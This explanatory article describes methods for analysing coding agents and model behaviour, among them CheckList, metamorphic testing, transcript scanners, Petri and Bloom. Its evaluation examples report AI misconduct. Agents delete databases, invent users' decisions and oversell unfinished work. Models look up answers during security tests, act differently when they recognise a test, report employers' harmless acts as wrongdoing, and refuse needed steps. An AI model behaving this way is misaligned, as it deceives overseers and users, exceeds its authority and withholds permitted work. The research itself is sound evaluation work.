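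Autonomous agents are harder to check because nobody may be watching when they act. In *SWE-chat*, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases, and they stopped to ask the user a question in only 3% of turns. The deleted databases show what can happen when such an agent has access to live systems. Better permissions would limit that damage, even without studying the model.

Shared faults are a better reason to study models. A programmer who never checks the file names in an archive puts one employer's software at risk, but a popular model that omits the check can repeat the mistake for thousands of companies. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 94% of the agent output it could identify on public GitHub to three tools, and 83% to Claude Code alone. These figures are rough because it counts different units for different tools. Churilov's 104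 shared package names and Nogueira's voting experiments are direct evidence that different models make some of the same mistakes. There is much less evidence that shared faults have caused the same incident at many companies at once.

The fourth claim is that human review is too limited to catch the failures that testing misses. The evidence supports this, although nobody has shown that people review agents' code worse than they review each other's.

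Together, these claims give a good reason to study models, because a finding about one model can help all its users, but they don't show that the research reduces harm. LSCBench shows teams where to add security tests, and a one-sentence reminder made most of the agents tested with it write more secure code. Those are measurable benefits in experiments, but there is no comparable evidence that live software fails less often. Findings can also become outdated when a company releases a new model.

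This makes behavioural analysis a supplement to ordinary safeguards. A team with no backups should fix that before it reads any research on agents.

### Who acts on the evidence

Open-source projects have changed their rules most visibly. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about how projects and companies are adapting pull requests to agents, and the response adopted most often was to restrict contributions. The Rust programming language project accepts model-written changes only in noncritical code, and only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance. The LLVM project, which makes tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The web browser project Ladybird now accepts code only from its maintainers. All the maintainers whose policies and statements Treude and Baltes reviewed were concerned about what projects can expect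 of contributors, and most were also concerned about who is responsible for a change. None of the measurements in the documents tested whether the adaptations improved review.

AI laboratories can address the cause of these failures. For example, Anthropic audited its computer-use training environments and identified specific ones to repair. Outsiders can't easily check how well such repairs work.

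Companies that buy coding agents publish little about how they choose them. The flight-delay experiment suggests that buyers should run each candidate agent many times on their own work. Most cannot repeat every published safety test, so they also depend on laboratories and independent researchers to report failures.

Regulators have so far concentrated on larger dangers than coding failures. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but most coding failures are far too minor to count as serious incidents. If an agent deletes a company's files, the company will usually have to rely on its backups and its contract with the supplier.

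## How is model behaviour analysed systematically?

Behavioural analysis studies what a model does across many controlled or recorded cases to find patterns that a single score doesn't show. In a controlled test, researchers change something in the input and see how the output changes. With recorded cases, they read trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work, and count the behaviours they find.

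### CheckList's three kinds of test

Software testers often check a program without looking at its code, by giving it inputs and inspecting the outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this practice to language models with a method called CheckList. A tester draws a grid whose rows are abilities the task requires, such as understanding negation or ignoring typing errors. The columns are three kinds of test, and the tester tries to fill each cell with tests.

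A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers that all test one ability. For a model that labels bug reports as urgent or not urgent, a test of negation might include "The app deletes my files when I press Save", which is urgent, and "The app no longer deletes my files", which isn't.

An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the name of the person who sent the report. A directional test makes a change that should either move the answer in one direction or leave it unchanged. For example, adding "This affects every customer" should never make the model reclassify an urgent report as one that can wait. Neither test needs a correct label for each report, so the tester can run both on thousands of real, unlabelled reports.

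Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Google's service failed 20.8% of tests in which only a place name changed. Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they had scored above 90% on the benchmark sentences that contained negation.

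In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours looking for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 significant bugs. Those given a list of abilities to test averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 bugs. Adding templates that generate many similar sentences raised the averages to 13.5 and 6.2, so most of the benefit came from the list. Each group had only six people.

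These results describe models from 2019, so they are a poor guide to current ones. The tests stay useful for longer because anyone can run them on a new model, but Anthropic points out that contamination and improvements in models' abilities make tests obsolete too.

### Testing without a known answer

CheckList took its invariance and directional tests from metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed in the 1990s for programs whose correct output is hard to know. For example, if a program finds the shortest route between two towns, checking its answer could mean solving the whole problem again. But on a map of two-way roads, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so if the program returns 118 km from Ashby to Milton and 131 km from Milton to Ashby, at least one answer is wrong.

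Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the program, R_i is a relation between two inputs and R_o is the relation that must then hold between their outputs. In the route example, R_i requires the second journey to be the first one reversed, and R_o requires the two distances to be equal. For code, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) gives the example of replacing a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. A model that judges whether the program has a bug should give the same answer for both versions.

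Cho and colleagues collected 191 of these relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on language tasks. In one case, GPT-4 gave a different answer about whether one sentence followed from another when the text was paraphrased. Of about 560,000 tests, 18% broke the relation. The researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Many of the others occurred because the altered text no longer meant quite the same thing. If those proportions hold throughout, about one test in nine revealed a real fault.

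The method also misses faults, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the test. The route program would pass if it returned 131 km in both directions when the right distance was 118 km.

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers. They gave seven older models real Java bugs, then the same bugs after changes that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming variables. The changes lowered success rates on Defects4J, a well-known set of bugs, by between 4.1% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Llama 3.1. The drops were smaller on a newer set of bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

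They compared these falls with how familiar the original code was to each model. They measured familiarity by negative log-likelihood, which for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one given 0.01 scores about 4.6. The falls were larger on code with low scores, as one would expect if the models had memorised it. This is good supporting evidence but not proof, since code can also be predictable because it is conventional.

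A harmless change also has to look natural. When Mahmud and colleagues planted too many decoys in a project, such as unused methods, agents often noticed and restored the original files with Git. The researchers then limited the number of files that could contain decoys. Without that limit, they would partly have measured how agents respond to obvious tampering.

### Labelling trajectories by hand

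Trajectories are unlabelled, so researchers first have to agree on categories such as "false premise". They usually begin by reading a few dozen runs and noting what went wrong in each. They then group the notes and write a codebook, which gives every category a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases. For instance, the codebook might allow the label "neglected a requirement" only if the requirement was in the agent's context when it acted.

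Two people then label the same sample independently. Where they disagree, they look for the unclear rule, rewrite it and try again on fresh runs. Once they agree well enough, they can divide the remaining runs between them.

Researchers often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 failed runs contained a false premise. Each answers yes for half the runs, and they agree on 90. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 50 runs, 25 where both said yes and 25 where both said no. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

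When a label is rare, two people can reach the same 90% agreement without ever applying the label to the same run. If each labels five of 100 runs and they choose none in common, they agree only on the 90 runs that neither labelled. Chance agreement is then 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05.

Critics often object that the labels in this kind of research are subjective. Having two people label the same data only partly addresses this, because people who learned the same codebook can make the same mistake. If both start from a language model's draft, as in the study of decisive errors, the draft may also bias them towards the same answer. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends one annotator for objective questions, such as whether code is valid, but suggests several for subjective ones. A stronger check is to compare the labels with something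 measured independently, as Shen and colleagues did by restarting agents before and after the steps that readers had marked.

### Using a model to read the transcripts

According to Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, a single agent's transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts that long, so researchers increasingly use language models to read them.

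*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for analysing model behaviour, based on the practice of government institutes and research groups in Britain and America. In its example, an agent has done unexpectedly badly on a set of computer security puzzles. The researchers start with a broad question, here whether they can trust the score. They collect the transcripts, discard incomplete runs and read some by hand. In this example, they find that the agent declined some necessary steps as "too dangerous".

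Once the question is narrowed to how often the agent refused, the next step is to build a scanner, an automatic check for one kind of event. Dubois and colleagues tried searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because models phrase them in many different ways. A scanner that uses a language model can recognise these too. Before using its results, the researchers compare a sample of them with human labels.

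That comparison matters most when the behaviour is rare. If 20 of 1,000 sessions contain a serious false report, a scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will flag 18 real cases and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong, even though both of its error rates are low.

Having several models review each transcript can help. CAISI (2025), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses three and combines their confidence scores. With this tool, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a security puzzle by finding the answer online, and one case in which o3 did so. The choice of reviewing model also matters. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner for flaws in models' written reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return its verdicts in a usable format, and the researchers settled on Claude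 Opus 4.6 only after many attempts to improve the scanner.

Transluce's tool, Docent, can start from a general question, such as why an agent fails on Terminal-Bench. Transluce suggests having a model identify what went wrong in each run, group similar failures, and keep dividing the groups until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. In an early use, Docent found a run in which GPT-4o began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after failing repeatedly. Docent can also turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions for an LLM judge. Its accuracy depends on those instructions, so users have to check it against human labels for each behaviour they study.

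Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how much work such instructions take. The researchers studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from their own staff. Among other behaviours, they measured overselling, where an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. Claude Fable drafted the rules for identifying it from a description and examples. The researchers tried the rules on 100 random sessions, reread the cases marked severe and revised the rules several times. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the agent's side in each severe case and decided whether to keep the verdict.

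In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved the choices as the user's decisions.

Claude Opus 5, used as the judge, flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Both rates are far below the 37% of work reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, but their count included minor claims. Transluce also mainly checked for false alarms, so the judge may have missed some severe cases. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

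### Petri, Bloom and models that recognise a test

Real sessions show only the situations that happened to arise. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, creates new ones. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls, while the model under test responds. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

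Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. In some scenarios, a model doing routine office work came across evidence of wrongdoing by its employer, and several models tried to report it. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The scores depend on which scenarios the researchers choose, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) treats them as meaningful mainly for comparing models.

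A more serious objection is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. To make tests harder to recognise, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo any implausible message. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But they also hid the temptations so well that some models never noticed them and therefore looked more restrained. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic didn't know how much the changes reduced that.

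A later add-on to Petri runs the test with the model's real standing instructions and scaffold, as Anthropic explained when it handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops AI evaluations. Recorded sessions like Transluce's largely avoid the problem because nobody was testing the model.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, in four stages. The first stage uses a model to analyse the description of the behaviour, the second generates scenarios, the third runs them, and the fourth scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

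The researchers tested Bloom by instructing Claude models to show ten odd habits, one at a time, and comparing them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is encouraging, though habits learned in training may be subtler than those a model is told to show.

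Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. A rank correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order, even if the scores themselves differ. A judge that gave every transcript two points too many could therefore have a perfect correlation but push many of them past the threshold of 7. For this reason, they also compared the scores in three bands, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the low and high ends.

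The model that plays the user can also change the result. For one planted habit, growing steadily more enthusiastic, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about one point with GPT-5 as the user and about six with the other models in that role. A rate from Bloom is therefore hard to interpret without the settings that produced it, and Gupta and colleagues ask people who use Bloom to publish both.

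### Why long runs fail more often

*Beyond Resolution Rates* analysed 9,374 recorded trajectories from 19 agents, which combined eight scaffolds with 14 models. Nearly every agent had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A script sorted each step into one of 13 types based on the action and its result, so an edit that caused a syntax error was a different type from a clean edit.

For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. Task difficulty can create this link because it is a confounder, something that affects both length and outcome. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps even when the agent succeeds. The difference in length therefore does not by itself show that long runs are a bad sign or that agents should give up sooner.

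An invented example with two tasks shows how this happens.

| Task | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 runs of 20 steps | 1 run of 15 steps |
| Hard | 1 run of 60 steps | 9 runs of 50 steps |
| Average over both | 24 steps | 46.5 steps |

On the easy task, the successful runs are five steps longer than the one failure, and on the hard task, the one success is ten steps longer than the failures. Averaged over both tasks, however, failed runs are almost twice as long as successful ones, because most of the failures come from the hard task, where runs are longer, and most of the successes come from the easy one.

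The real data showed the same pattern. In 416 of the 500 tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed. When the researchers compared runs within each of these tasks, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer in 263 of these tasks.

It doesn't follow that extra steps help. Within a task, the successes and failures come from different agents, and a stronger agent might take more steps and also succeed more often for other reasons. Separating the effect of extra steps from that of the agent's ability would require several runs by the same agent on the same task, but the study had only one run per agent on each task.

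An agent's success was more closely related to the order of its work than to the length. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing also solved more (0.50). Each agent worked in much the same way on small and large tasks.

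These are still correlations across 19 agents. Newer models tend to read before they edit, but they are also better at programming, so making a weak agent read first might not help. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing, and the study cites other research in which agents' own tests made only a marginal difference. An experiment could settle this by telling the same agent to read first in a random half of its runs.

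### Twelve simple tasks that no agent solved

There were 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved. In 12 of these, the official fix changed at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that it would take less than an hour. The researchers compared these 12 with 25 equally small tasks that every agent had solved, and then read the best agents' attempts.

The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. The researchers concluded that in ten tasks the agent had made its change in the wrong part of the program's design. In another, it abandoned a correct fix, and in the last it lacked knowledge of the right commands for the typesetting system TeX.

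One of the ten involved Matplotlib, which doubles a chart's resolution on some high-density screens. The program saved the doubled value with the chart, so the resolution doubled again each time the user saved and reopened it, from 200 to 400 to 800. The official fix used three lines to restore the original value before saving. The best agent identified the doubling but changed four files that control the display in an attempt to prevent it.

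This shows that the length of a fix is a poor guide to its difficulty. The researchers attribute the failures to weak reasoning about how the parts of a program fit together, but faulty tests, like those OpenAI's audit found, may explain some of them. In one of the 12 tasks, the bug report suggested a fix but the official solution used a different design, so an agent that followed the report could fail.

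### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Several agents shared a scaffold or a model, so the study could also compare the effects of each. Among agents using the SWE-agent scaffold, changing the model moved the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the scaffold had a smaller effect, which shrank with newer models from 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

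The study also counted how often two agents both solved or both failed a task. Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 93% of the tasks, while pairs with the same scaffold and different models agreed on between 47% and 88%. Part of that difference comes from how many tasks each agent solves. Two agents that each solve about 79% of the tasks would agree on about 67% of them by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.8 for the Claude Opus 4.5 pair. An agent that solves 23% of the tasks can agree with one that solves 67% on at most 56% of them, even if they share a scaffold.

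The size of each effect also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The models ranged from the old Claude 3 Opus to much stronger ones, while the scaffolds were all good enough for someone to submit to a public leaderboard. The effects can also differ on other tasks, such as DualGauge's security tasks, where GPT-5.4 did more than twice as well in Codex as in OpenHands. For ordinary Python bugs, though, a team with a weak model will probably gain more from a better model than from a new scaffold.

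### Can other researchers repeat the work?

The trajectories in *Beyond Resolution Rates* are public, so others can check its counts. Many studies are harder to check. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and their accompanying materials, for problems in seven areas: code, data, documentation, software environment, version records, model details, and access or legal rights. For example, a paper might link to an empty code repository or leave out the temperature setting.

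Practice had improved modestly in recent years, but gaps remained in all the main areas. Some conferences award badges to papers whose materials pass a check. Siddiq and colleagues found that a badge often showed that the materials existed but didn't guarantee that the code would run or keep working.

The researchers judged the materials mainly by inspecting them, not by repeating the experiments, so the study doesn't show how many of the published results are wrong. Even with complete materials, an experiment on a hosted model can't be repeated exactly once the company changes or withdraws the model. Other researchers can repeat the method on a newer model, as Churilov did with the package-name prompts. But if the result differs, they may not be able to tell whether the models have changed or the original finding was mistaken.

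### Has the analysis improved anything?

The clearest improvements so far are in the tests, which now give developers a more accurate picture of a model but don't change the model. After finding that agents had looked up answers, CAISI changed how it runs its evaluations and now recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench and removed faulty problems.

There is less evidence that this kind of testing leads to better products. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the services they had tested. The team already had its own tests for negation and years of customer reports, yet it found many new bugs with about 20 CheckList tests. The team planned to fix them in the next version, but the study ended before anyone could measure the result.

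In Petri's 2026 tests, newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better than their predecessors on most of the traits scored. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from studying earlier failures, because the developers also changed many other things.

The most direct evidence comes from bug repair. Liu and colleagues used their list of common failures to design a reviewer that helped an agent fix bugs it had previously failed to fix. Even this evidence leaves the size of the benefit uncertain, because they did not rerun the agent without the reviewer.
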